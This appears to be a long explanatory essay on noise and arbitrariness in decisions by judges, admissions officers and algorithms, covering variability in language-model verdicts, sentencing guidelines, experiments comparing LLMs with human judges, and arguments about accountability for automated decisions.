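| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Overall, seeing the higher score raised the likelihood of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. There was no clear effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, or in any demographic group that Lee and colleagues examined.

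The effects did not grow steadily with the gap between the two models' scores, though they should have if officers had been following the scores. When Model 1's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.6% of those whose officers saw the lower one. (The article prints this difference with a minus sign, apparently by mistake.) When the gap was five points, applicants did better if officers saw the lower score.

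The experiment rules out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one extra point would still improve a person's chances by a quarter. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence that the choice of model made no difference.

The officers may have been so steady because they paid little attention to the scores, or because they used them but disregarded modest differences. Lee and colleagues could not tell which. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but a strong application would impress a reader even if the score were hidden. If the officers mostly ignored the scores, the tool was of little use to them, and the arbitrary choice of model did little harm.

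It probably also mattered that the university presented the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and that no applicant advanced or dropped out because of a score alone. Officials elsewhere have followed scores more closely, as Virginia judges did in sentencing. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.75, so if the university had automatically rejected everyone in the bottom half, the choice of model would have reversed the result for about 23% of applicants, on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

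### Why language models change their answers

A large language model can give different answers to the same input, even if nobody has retrained it. It writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model reading a bail file gives "release" a probability of 55% and "detain" 45%. If it answers in one word, it will recommend detention in about 45 of every 100 runs. In a longer answer, an early difference in wording can change the reasoning that follows.

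Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and at 0 the model should always choose the likeliest, which here is "release". In practice, some variation remains because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how the provider groups one user's request with others, and a tiny difference can change the model's choice when two options are almost equally likely.

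Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't stop small changes in wording from changing the answer. If rephrasing the instructions lowers the probability of "release" from 55% to 49%, the model goes from always recommending release to always recommending detention. The recommendation depends on a choice of phrase that nobody thought important.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much the verdicts of two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, vary between runs. Each model chose the better of two answers to questions in areas such as coding, mathematics and ethics, judging each of 29 pairs 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same pair. Two runs disagree with each other more often than that. If a pair had exactly that rate and only two possible verdicts, the chance that two runs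 differ would be 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or about 23%.

Consistency also varied widely between pairs. Each model gave the same verdict in all 50 runs for about a third of the pairs, but for more than a quarter of them, over 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. In the worst case, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the runs, counting ties as a third possible verdict.

The test was demanding because Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality. The runs also weren't strictly identical, since the order of the two answers changed at random. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever answer came first, and this steady bias may explain some of its changes of verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

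Newer models appear to be more stable, although the evidence comes from a different kind of test. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four models 3,822 short passages, each about two people and a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of them lacked stamina. The model had to decide whether the passage favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then altered the spelling and punctuation but kept the meaning, and counted how often the verdict changed. These are the results for a moderate amount of alteration:

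| Model and release date | Lost punctuation and capitals | Typing errors | Both, plus informal spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B (June 2026) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The two models from 2026 changed far fewer verdicts than the one from 2024. This result isn't directly comparable with Yagubyan's 13.6%, which came from repeated runs on a different task. Ryu and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-5.4 contradicts itself on an unaltered passage.

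Neither study used court cases. Choosing the better of two good answers, or deciding whom a short passage favours, is unlike weighing a criminal record or an asylum claim. The percentages show that the problem exists and differs between models, but not how often a language model's decision about a defendant would change.

Ryu and colleagues also found that altered spelling turned neutral verdicts into biased ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse, though the imbalance was smaller in the more stable models. A model that seems merely unreliable on untidy text may therefore be making errors in a consistent direction. If it assessed applicants' written statements, it might disadvantage people who spell badly.

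Greater stability doesn't guarantee better answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something and then check their own work, for instance by rewriting a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then trying to answer it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. However, ten models are a small sample, and checking one's own work is different from repeating a judgement.

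### One arbitrary rule used everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule can do more harm when many organisations share it. In their view, an arbitrary decision by one employer does not ordinarily wrong the person it affects. A company that rejects people because of some irrelevant detail in their CVs is being foolish, but those people can apply elsewhere. When many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, that detail may shut a person out of a whole range of jobs. Creel and Hellman think the arbitrariness becomes a moral problem because of this systematic exclusion.

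Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everybody applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently and at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same algorithm, the chance is 50%. With real reviewers, the chance falls between the two, because they have some idea of who is suitable. The second row of the table assumes that each employer rejects 20% of the stronger half of applicants and 80% of the weaker half.

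| How the ten employers decide | Applicants who receive ten rejections |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.1% |
| Independently, with some knowledge of who is suitable | 5.4% |
| Two unrelated algorithms, each used by five employers | 25% |
| One shared algorithm | 50% |

The average applicant receives five rejections in every row. Sharing an algorithm concentrates rejections on the same people without increasing the total. Noise between employers has a benefit here, because an applicant whom one employer misjudges may do better with the next.

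A shared algorithm isn't necessarily unfair. If it were accurate and all the jobs required the same skills, most applicants rejected ten times would be unsuitable for any of the jobs. A shared error is also easier to correct, as when one manufacturer changed what its hospital algorithm predicted. Creel and Hellman object to the arbitrary part of the result, which predictive multiplicity suggests can be large even when no alternative model is more accurate.

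### Averaging models and drawing lots

One remedy is to train many models and average their predictions, much as averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists removed many of their individual peculiarities. Suppose that the predictions of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, like those of the two in the admissions experiment. If one team averages ten models and another team averages ten others, the two averages will have a correlation of about 0.97. With a cut-off at the midpoint, the share of applicants who would get opposite results falls from 23% to about 8%.

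The same approach works for a language model if it judges a case in several separate runs and the majority verdict is used. In Yagubyan's data, the vote needed 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 runs 95% of the time on average, and 15 for the least stable pairs. Voting helps least in the closest cases. If a model chooses one of two verdicts in 54% of runs, a vote of 11 runs will produce that verdict only about 61% of the time.

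Averaging several models costs more than using one, and it can make a decision harder to explain because no single set of weights produced it. It also doesn't remove errors that the models share. Ten models trained on arrest records will all reflect the same policing. Averaging makes a score less arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Creel and Hellman's objection, because if every employer used the same average, they would all still reject the same people.

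Creel and Hellman suggest introducing randomness, which breaks up the pattern of exclusion. The randomness need not apply to every applicant. Suppose the ten employers share an algorithm and each shortlists 500 of the same 1,000 applicants. Each shortlists the 300 with the highest scores, rejects the 300 with the lowest, and holds its own draw to pick 200 of the 400 in between. The number of applicants rejected by all ten falls from 500 to about 300, because almost everyone in the middle group is shortlisted by at least one employer.

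Employers lose some accuracy by using a draw. If 55% of the upper half of the middle group are suitable and 45% of the lower half are, picking by score would find 110 suitable people and a draw would find about 100. Each employer's shortlist of 500 would therefore include about ten fewer suitable people. The loss would be smaller if scores in the middle group predicted suitability less well, and larger if the draw included applicants whom the algorithm could reliably tell apart.

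A lottery can also give two applicants with identical files different results, and the one who loses can't learn anything from the rejection. The employer would have to record each draw, because otherwise a manager could repeat it until a favoured candidate won. Variation between runs of a language model is a poor substitute for a planned lottery, because nobody has chosen the odds or decided which applicants should be in the draw.

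Lotteries are much harder to justify for bail decisions, because a rejected applicant can enter other draws but a defendant can't take the same decision to other judges. If two defendants pose nearly the same risk, a draw gives them an equal chance of release, but luck still decides which one goes to jail. Averaging several models suits bail decisions better, since it at least makes the result depend less on which model the court bought.

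## When differences between decisions are justified

Averaging removes differences between decisions even when there are good reasons for them. Few people would want an algorithm to treat the two Houston assault cases alike, for instance, when one of the men had hit a baby. Ruth Chang, Oxford's Professor of Jurisprudence (the philosophy of law), argues that nobody can recognise noise without first deciding which differences matter. She made this argument in 2020, in reply to Sunstein's talk at the university's Institute for Ethics in AI.

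### Chang's argument about like cases

Sunstein's talk seemed to offer a use for algorithms that everyone could accept. People may never agree about which decisions are biased, but surely they want the same facts to get the same answer. Chang replied that this aim is less neutral than it looks. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions about like cases.
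2. Two cases are alike only if the differences between them are irrelevant to the decision.
3. Whether a difference is relevant is a value judgement.
4. Therefore, nobody can identify noise without first making a value judgement.

Chang gives the example of a parent during the Covid pandemic whose teenage son asks to stay up with friends past midnight. The parent refuses one Friday but agrees three weeks later, when infections are falling and the boy has spent too long alone in his room. The circumstances have changed in ways that matter, so the difference between the two answers is not noise, even though they look inconsistent. A person who treats the wrong differences as relevant is biased, and she concludes that "one person's noise is another person's bias".

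The argument works well against studies that compare different cases. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission reported that sentences for similar offenders had become more alike since it introduced its sentencing guidelines. But it had used the factors in those guidelines to decide which cases were similar. Anderson and colleagues point out that the result only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines more closely. Someone who thought the guidelines ignored important facts would have grouped the cases differently and might have found more disparity.

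### Identical files

Sunstein's reply at the event is the best answer to Chang. Everyone in a noise audit judges the same file, so differences between cases can't explain why their judgements differ. In 1974, for instance, researchers reported on 50 federal judges who had received identical files. In one case the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. People can disagree about what the offender deserved and still agree that his sentence depended on which judge he got.

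Anderson and colleagues define disparity as the variation that would result if a single offender went through the system before every possible combination of decision-makers. By this definition, a law that punishes crack cocaine more heavily than powdered cocaine creates no disparity, however unjust it may be, because every judge must follow it. When a court assigns real cases at random, researchers can measure this disparity without deciding which individual cases are alike.

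Chang's conclusion is therefore too strong, although values still matter in deciding whether the variation is unwanted. She mentioned an Israeli study in which judges seemed more willing to grant parole after lunch, and suggested that their decisions after lunch might be more accurate. Sunstein accepted that if judges are too harsh before lunch, inconsistent leniency might be better than consistent harshness, but he still thought it very unfair for a prisoner's freedom to depend on the judges' mealtimes. The variation is noise even if the leniency it brings is a reason for a court not to remove it.

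John Tasioulas, the institute's director, raised a harder objection. Punishment serves several values that have no common measure, so there may be no single correct sentence for a crime, only a range of acceptable ones. If so, one judge could give three years and another five without either making a mistake, and some people may value having a particular human being make the choice. Sunstein called it a scandal for identical offenders to receive sentences that far apart. Chang said she would prefer a "messier" world, where luck affects sentences only within a narrow range such as four and a half to five years, to one where everybody gets exactly five.

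Tasioulas's view explains how both judges could be right, but it doesn't justify making a man's sentence depend on which judge he happens to get. The man sentenced to five years serves two more than the other, and nobody can give him a reason related to his crime. A narrower range of sentences reduces this unfairness. If the difference were half a year, many people might accept some luck so that judges could respond to facts that aren't in any file.

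### Whether weighted numbers are enough

Chang also claims that algorithms suit only "computationally tractable" problems. For these, somebody must be able to express each relevant factor, and its weight relative to the others, as a number. She thinks most decisions people care about don't meet this condition. For example, there may be no scale for measuring a friend's kindness, and she says many philosophers believe that refusing to rank friends in this way is part of friendship.

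Chang makes the same point about bail. A good judge might worry about the safety of a defendant who has informed on his gang, or think that a show of trust from someone in authority could change a defendant's life. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates leaves out both concerns. Chang also worries that the question put to an algorithm can hide a bias. Suppose a new mother uses one to decide whether to return to work or stay at home with her baby. The question assumes that mothers who stay at home will fall behind in their careers, when it may be better to ask how to change that.

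Sunstein replied that the New York bail data contained no evidence that such concerns explained the judges' decisions, and that the law forbade judges to consider them. He added that a court that wanted to pursue other aims could build them into the algorithm. He was right about that, at least for measurable aims, but he overstated the evidence. Rambachan's later test, which allowed for some other aims, found systematic mistakes by at least 20% of the judges. The decisions of judges who passed the test were compatible with accurate predictions and a consistent set of aims.

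Chang's claim also does not show that judges weigh the relevant factors well when they sentence offenders, though perhaps no formula can properly represent what they weigh. A judge who has no scale for comparing an offender's remorse with a victim's suffering must still choose a number of months in prison, and the judges in the 1981 study chose very different numbers.

### Discretion, equity and mercy on a hard case

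Discretion is the legal power to choose among several permitted results. TRAC, a research centre that publishes the sentencing records of federal judges, defends it in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, arguing that no set of rules can replace individual judgement of all the circumstances. The two main reasons for judges to use discretion to depart from a rule are equity and mercy. Equity, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, means correcting a general rule when it would produce an injustice that its makers did not foresee. Mercy means punishing an offender less than he or she deserves, out of compassion.

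Suppose a rule sets a sentence of five years in prison for smuggling a certain amount of cocaine. Ana smuggled that amount for money. Beth smuggled the same amount because a dealer had threatened her son, but the threat was not immediate enough to count as a legal defence. Judge 1 thinks the threat should reduce Beth's sentence, and Judge 2 does not.

| Sentence in years | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
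| Rule | 5 | 5 |
| Judge 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 5 |

Judge 1 appeals to equity. The rule measures guilt by the amount of cocaine, which is a poor measure in Beth's case. As Chang says, whether the threat should count is a value judgement. But Beth's sentence also depends on which judge she gets, and no fact about Beth can justify that. In the error equation, the noise squared is 1.125 regardless of what sentence she deserves.

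What Beth deserves does determine whether the rule is better than the judges. If Ana deserves five years and Beth two, the rule's mean squared error is 4.5 and the judges' is 2.25, so the court should keep its noisy judges. If Beth deserves five years too, perhaps because the legislature considered threats of this kind and decided they should not count, the rule makes no errors and the judges' mean squared error is still 2.25. The rule does better than the judges if Beth deserves more than three and a half years.

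The court may also be able to improve the rule. If it decides that a threat to a close relative should take three years off a sentence, every judge will give Ana five years and Beth two. Somebody would still have to judge whether a threat was real, and the new rule would fail when another unforeseen circumstance arose. But a good equitable reason to depart from a rule once is often also a reason to change it for everybody.

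Mercy is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. Suppose that Cara smuggled cocaine for money and deserves five years in prison, but is dying. A judge could send her home while accepting that she deserves the sentence. If courts release every dying offender, they are following a rule, which an algorithm could apply. If they leave the decision to each judge, another dying woman may spend her last months in prison because her case went to a different judge. A defender of mercy could reply that this woman has no complaint, since she got what she deserved and nobody has a right to mercy. That reply works for a private lender who forgives one debt and collects another, but it is less convincing for a court, which acts for the public and should give the same plea the same consideration.

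### The US federal sentencing guidelines

The United States has tried both approaches in its federal courts, first binding judges with detailed rules and later making the rules advisory. Before 1987, federal judges had wide freedom to choose a sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts could rarely review their choices. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to reduce unwarranted differences between the sentences of similar offenders. Its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy, a liberal, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative. Liberals stressed equal treatment, while conservatives also thought judges were too lenient.

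The Act created the Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. They amount to an algorithm on paper. The judge scores the seriousness of the offence, puts the offender's criminal record into a category, and looks up both in a table of 258 boxes. Each box contains a narrow range, such as 24 to 30 months, in which the maximum is 25% above the minimum. Judges could go outside the range if the prosecutor confirmed that the offender had helped to prosecute somebody else, or if the judge could show that the case was atypical in a way that the Commission had not adequately considered. The second exception left some room for equity.

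Anderson and colleagues found that the gap between two typical judges' average sentences was 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93, down from 17% (4.9 months). The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but by only a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. Calculated from these figures, the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35 (counting acquittals and dismissed cases as zero). Congress had also introduced long minimum sentences for certain crimes, including most drug offences, so the guidelines were not the only change.

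The improvement was modest partly because the guidelines were never fully binding. By the mid-1990s, judges were going below the range in nearly 20% of cases because the offender had helped prosecutors, and departing from it in another 10% to 12% because the case was atypical. In many other cases, the prosecution and defence agreed on the facts that determined the range.

Many judges disliked the system from the start. *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines* recounts that more than a hundred district courts struck down the Act, though the Supreme Court upheld the Commission in 1989. In a 1996 survey, 73% of district judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. As a senior Justice Department official, Stephen Trott had urged the Commission to allow judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease". Anderson and colleagues accept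 that the guidelines may have created unwarranted uniformity, which their measure cannot detect. If every judge gave Beth five years, the difference between judges would be zero even if all of them thought the sentence unjust.

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory guidelines violated the right to trial by jury, and made them advisory. In two 2007 decisions, it told appeal courts to defer more to sentencing judges and allowed those judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policies. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that the differences between judges had doubled.

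In an earlier version, Yang's 2013 working paper, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six colleagues, if severity follows a bell curve) added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions, compared with the average judge. Yang also describes a study of ten Boston judges by the legal scholar Ryan Scott. Some continued to go below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, while others did so in up to 53%.

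Prosecutors also appear to have contributed to these differences by choosing whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence partly according to which judge had the case. If they bring such charges mainly before lenient judges, the judges' sentences will look more alike than their views are, and if they bring them mainly before harsh judges, the sentences will look less alike. Yang warns that restricting only judges may leave a large part of the problem unaddressed.

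The spread did not grow everywhere. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges who worked in the same city. Law360 reports that in Oklahoma City the gap between judges, measured against the guideline minimum, shrank from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17. Over the same period, the average sentence there fell from 1% below the minimum to more than 19% below. Judges can evidently become both more lenient and more alike without a binding rule, although this example involves only six or seven judges, and one judge leaving could have changed the gap considerably.

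Evidence is also mixed on whether the greater discretion judges had after *Booker* made sentencing more or less fair between races. Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) found that Black defendants received two months more in prison than White defendants after *Booker*. The American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) presents research by Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi that found no evidence of an increase in racial disparity. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence, which let them include differences that arise when prosecutors choose charges and negotiate guilty pleas.

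A larger difference between judges also does not prove that sentences became less just. In the smuggling example, binding guidelines would make both judges give an average of five years. If the guidelines became advisory, Judge 1's average would fall to three and a half years, creating a gap of a year and a half. Some of that gap might come from Judge 1 giving Beth the sentence she deserves. But the same gap could appear if judges indulged their prejudices more freely, and a researcher could not distinguish the two cases by comparing averages.

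In a 2010 survey, 75% of judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose the old mandatory ones. Their experience makes their views relevant, but they may also have wanted to keep their own powers. Kate Stith, who helped to measure the guidelines' effect in the 1990s, and Amy Baron-Evans later argued that *Booker* had improved the quality and transparency of sentencing. None of these studies measured whether individual sentences got better, which would require some agreement about what each offender deserved.

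### Language models as strict judges

Large language models offer a different test, because the ones that researchers have tried follow legal rules more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run with 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point.

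A decision-maker who cares only about the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the portrait. GPT-4o did so, as did law students in the same experiment. The judges, however, were influenced by sympathy but not much by precedent. The researchers, Posner and Saran, then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even after they told it to consider sympathy.

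Posner and Saran then compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a more technical question. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the court had to decide which state's law applied after a passenger was hurt in a traffic accident while a friend was giving him a lift. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might be to use the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might be to use the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

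GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but that difference could be due to chance.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran six experiments on conflicts between a legal rule and the just result in a particular case. They collected roughly 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The people gave some weight to both the rule and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Requiring reasons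 and supplying precedents both affected people's decisions but made little difference to the models' decisions.

The models became a little less strict when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case. They were still far more rigid than people, and their answers to the same case varied much less. Newer models have since replaced these, and the results may not hold for them.

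The models' response to instructions supports part of Chang's argument. If "follow the law" and "do justice" produce different results, whoever writes the instruction settles the conflict between them for every case. Users of such a system would see very consistent decisions and might not realise that one official's wording had replaced the separate views of many judges.

### Whether strictness is a merit or a defect

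Posner and Saran regard the judges' departures from the law as a strength. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they say human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and infer that it was a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than they are.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because judges are better than students at many parts of their job but need not be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. The experiment compared a sympathetic defendant with an unsympathetic one, so its result could mean that judges were kind to the first or hard on the second. Leniency towards Beth because of the threat to her son might count as equity, but leniency towards a defendant because he seems pleasant is closer to the New York judges' habit of releasing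 people who looked well groomed. To justify the judges' decisions, one would need to show that the facts that influenced them should have influenced them.

The judges' decisions are harder to defend in the accident case. There may be good reasons to bend a technical rule about which state's law applies, especially when following it would leave an injured person with nothing. But a judge who misreads the facts or misapplies the test has made a mistake, and equity doesn't justify it. For this kind of question, GPT-5's consistency seems to be an advantage.

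Low variability also needs careful interpretation, because repeated answers from one model resemble one judge's answers on many different days and should vary less than answers from many different people. Even so, the comparison is relevant to policy, because a court system could replace many judges with one model. Defendants with the same facts would then get nearly the same treatment. If the model wrongly gave Beth five years, everyone in her position would get five years, whereas the judges in the example would have given about half of them two. The judges' disagreement would also have shown the court that its rule might need changing.

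The models' consistency also depends on the task. The National Law Review reports that inconsistent output is common in current generative AI for legal work, which fits the changes of verdict Yagubyan found when a model had to choose between two close answers. Katz and Zamir's results come from particular models and written cases, so a lawyer should not assume that a model will give the same answer twice on another legal task.

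Even a perfectly stable model is open to a further objection. The Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) outlines an argument by Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen that using language models to find the ordinary meaning of a law replaces the judge's own decision with a prediction of what many other people think, including their biases. Posner has a related worry about who should answer for the decision. When a case could go either way, he wants a person to make the choice "so we can argue about it".

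### What written cases cannot show

All these experiments used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented or adapted cases. Anderson and colleagues explain why vignettes can mislead. The 50 judges in the 1974 study received their files by post, never saw a defendant or heard a lawyer argue, and knew that nobody would go to prison, so they may have taken less care than they would in court.

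The judges also seem to have made different assumptions about parole. A later reanalysis concluded that much of their apparent disagreement came from different expectations about how long the offender would actually serve. Suppose two judges both want a man to spend four years in prison. One expects the parole board to release him after a third of his sentence and gives him twelve years, while the other expects him to serve all of it and gives him four. They agree about the punishment he deserves, but he would serve different terms if the same parole board handled both sentences.

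Using language models avoids some of these problems, such as human participants getting bored with an unpaid questionnaire, but a model's training data may include accounts of the war crimes case, or even of the original experiment. A written case also gives the model undisputed facts, with the legally relevant ones already selected. In a real trial, much of the work is finding out whether a threat happened and whether the witness who describes it is telling the truth.

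The researchers must also decide in advance which answer is legally correct and which facts are irrelevant. That is reasonable for a technical question about which state's law applies. But in a case like Beth's, where people disagree about which facts should count, a score for following the law measures how strict the judge was, not whether the sentence was just. A vignette also cannot show what happens afterwards, such as whether Beth smuggles drugs again after two years in prison, or whether an appeal court accepts the judge's reasons for leniency.

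## Why accountability is said to need people

Posner wants a person to decide close cases so that other people have somebody to argue with. This is a demand for accountability, a relation in which an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. A full description of the relation specifies who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory. A trial judge, for example, answers to an appeal court for the reasons behind a sentence, and the court can change the sentence.

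An algorithm can be accurate and transparent, and its decisions can be explained, without anyone being accountable for them. A tool could be right 95% of the time while nobody answers for the other 5%. A council could let outsiders see how its housing system works by publishing the code, and still have no official who must defend it. An applicant may be told by letter that her income is over the limit, but if the figure is wrong, she needs somebody who can look at it again.

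### The argument from answerability

Many objections to automated decisions rely on some version of this argument:

1. People subject to serious decisions have a right to reasons, and to someone who can be called to answer for the decision.
2. An algorithm cannot answer for a decision in that sense.
3. So a person or an office must own each serious decision that an algorithm produces.
4. Nobody can own a decision without the power to examine and change it.
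5. Therefore, some person or office must have that power.

The argument doesn't require a person to check every case. It might be enough for an agency to answer for a whole system and be able to correct or stop it.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts the first premise. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) points out that officials often act without giving reasons. Trial judges reject objections to evidence, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without saying why. A state that had to justify everything it did could not function. But the premise concerns serious decisions, and somebody can later demand reasons for many of those. For example, a police officer who stops a pedestrian may have to defend the stop in court.

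Huq accepts that some coercive decisions need good grounds, but he thinks algorithmic decisions can have them, because people supply the reasons in advance when they choose the data and test the model. Those are reasons for adopting a rule, but they don't show that the facts about a particular person are right. Huq himself discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor's complaint was about her own record, so the designers' reasons for building the check could not have answered it.

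### Whether an algorithm can answer

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that algorithms make accountability easier. In *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he imagines a process for awarding a benefit that may be biased against some group. If a person makes the awards, investigators can ask whether he was fair, but he may lie or fail to notice his own prejudice. With an algorithm, they can check whether it received information about group membership, run it again with that information changed, or compare the results for different groups. Felten argues that when an algorithm seems impenetrable, it is usually because somebody has chosen to keep it or its data secret.

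Felten is right that investigators can run tests on an algorithm that they can't run on a person, though a complicated model may be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret. But the tests show how a result came about, and accountability also requires someone to justify it. One of his readers recalled an aunt, a biology professor, who asked for a set of weights for tests and homework that would give particular students the grades she had already picked. Anyone could have re-run the formula and found nothing wrong, but they would have had to ask the professor why it had those weights.

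Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, object that critics hold digital systems to a standard that governments don't meet. Officials forget things, get tired and have prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. The procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies are also algorithms, in their view, and are far from transparent. They want officials to ask, case by case, whether machine learning suits a task and would demonstrably improve on current practice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that human failings don't settle the matter, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

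The comparison Coglianese and Lai propose is fair for accuracy and openness, and the evidence on bail and medical testing gives it some support. It is less relevant to the second premise. An official's mind may be as opaque as any model, but a tribunal can still question her, and her employer can dismiss her if her answers are poor. A government can switch off an algorithm, but nobody faces consequences unless someone has to answer for using it.

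Language models complicate accountability because they can write reasons on request. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence from disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool might well produce a good argument, but it has no duty to defend the argument and nothing to lose if the argument is wrong. Any accountability for the ruling must therefore come from the referee who signs it.

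### What it takes to own a decision

The fourth premise explains why that signature may mean little. A referee could hardly read the transcript of a long hearing in five minutes. Under the Nevada plan, the agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. This could help the agency find faults in the tool, but it could also make signing easier than disagreeing. A referee who has the legal power to change a ruling, but no time to find out whether it needs changing, is responsible for it only formally.

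A whole agency can be in the same position. In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that decided how much care disabled people should get. It reduced one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". When the case reached a federal court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. They had also missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them. The court ordered the agency to stop using the algorithm.

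Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that such cases undermine the justification for having agencies at all. Legislatures give agencies power because the world is complicated and agencies are supposed to have the expertise and flexibility to deal with it. An agency that hands its decisions to a system it can neither explain nor adjust has given up both. They ask why a legislature that likes automation shouldn't then hire the software company directly.

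Much of their evidence comes from lawsuits, which tend to involve systems that went badly wrong, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They still recommend technology that adds to an agency's expertise, such as tools that help it model the effects of a policy. Their criticism would not apply to an agency whose own staff had tested a tool, understood its limits and could change it.

### Whether every case needs a person

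Huq mainly criticises the right of an individual to have a person decide, or decide again, after an algorithm has given its result. One of his objections is that people who deserve to lose (he calls them the "Elizabeth Taylors") will use this right as well as people the system has wronged (the "Catherine Taylors"). He expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, and he doubts that reviewers can easily tell true stories from false ones.

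For example, suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 40 of the people wrongly refused and 200 of those rightly refused. If reviewers decide 80% of each group's appeals correctly, they correct 32 mistakes but overturn 40 correct refusals. Studies of human review can test whether real reviewers do better than this.

Huq also argues that if an algorithm lacks important information, the agency should improve the algorithm, because correcting cases one at a time leaves the fault in place. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which must at least avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), Coglianese welcomes Huq's conclusion and describes it as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

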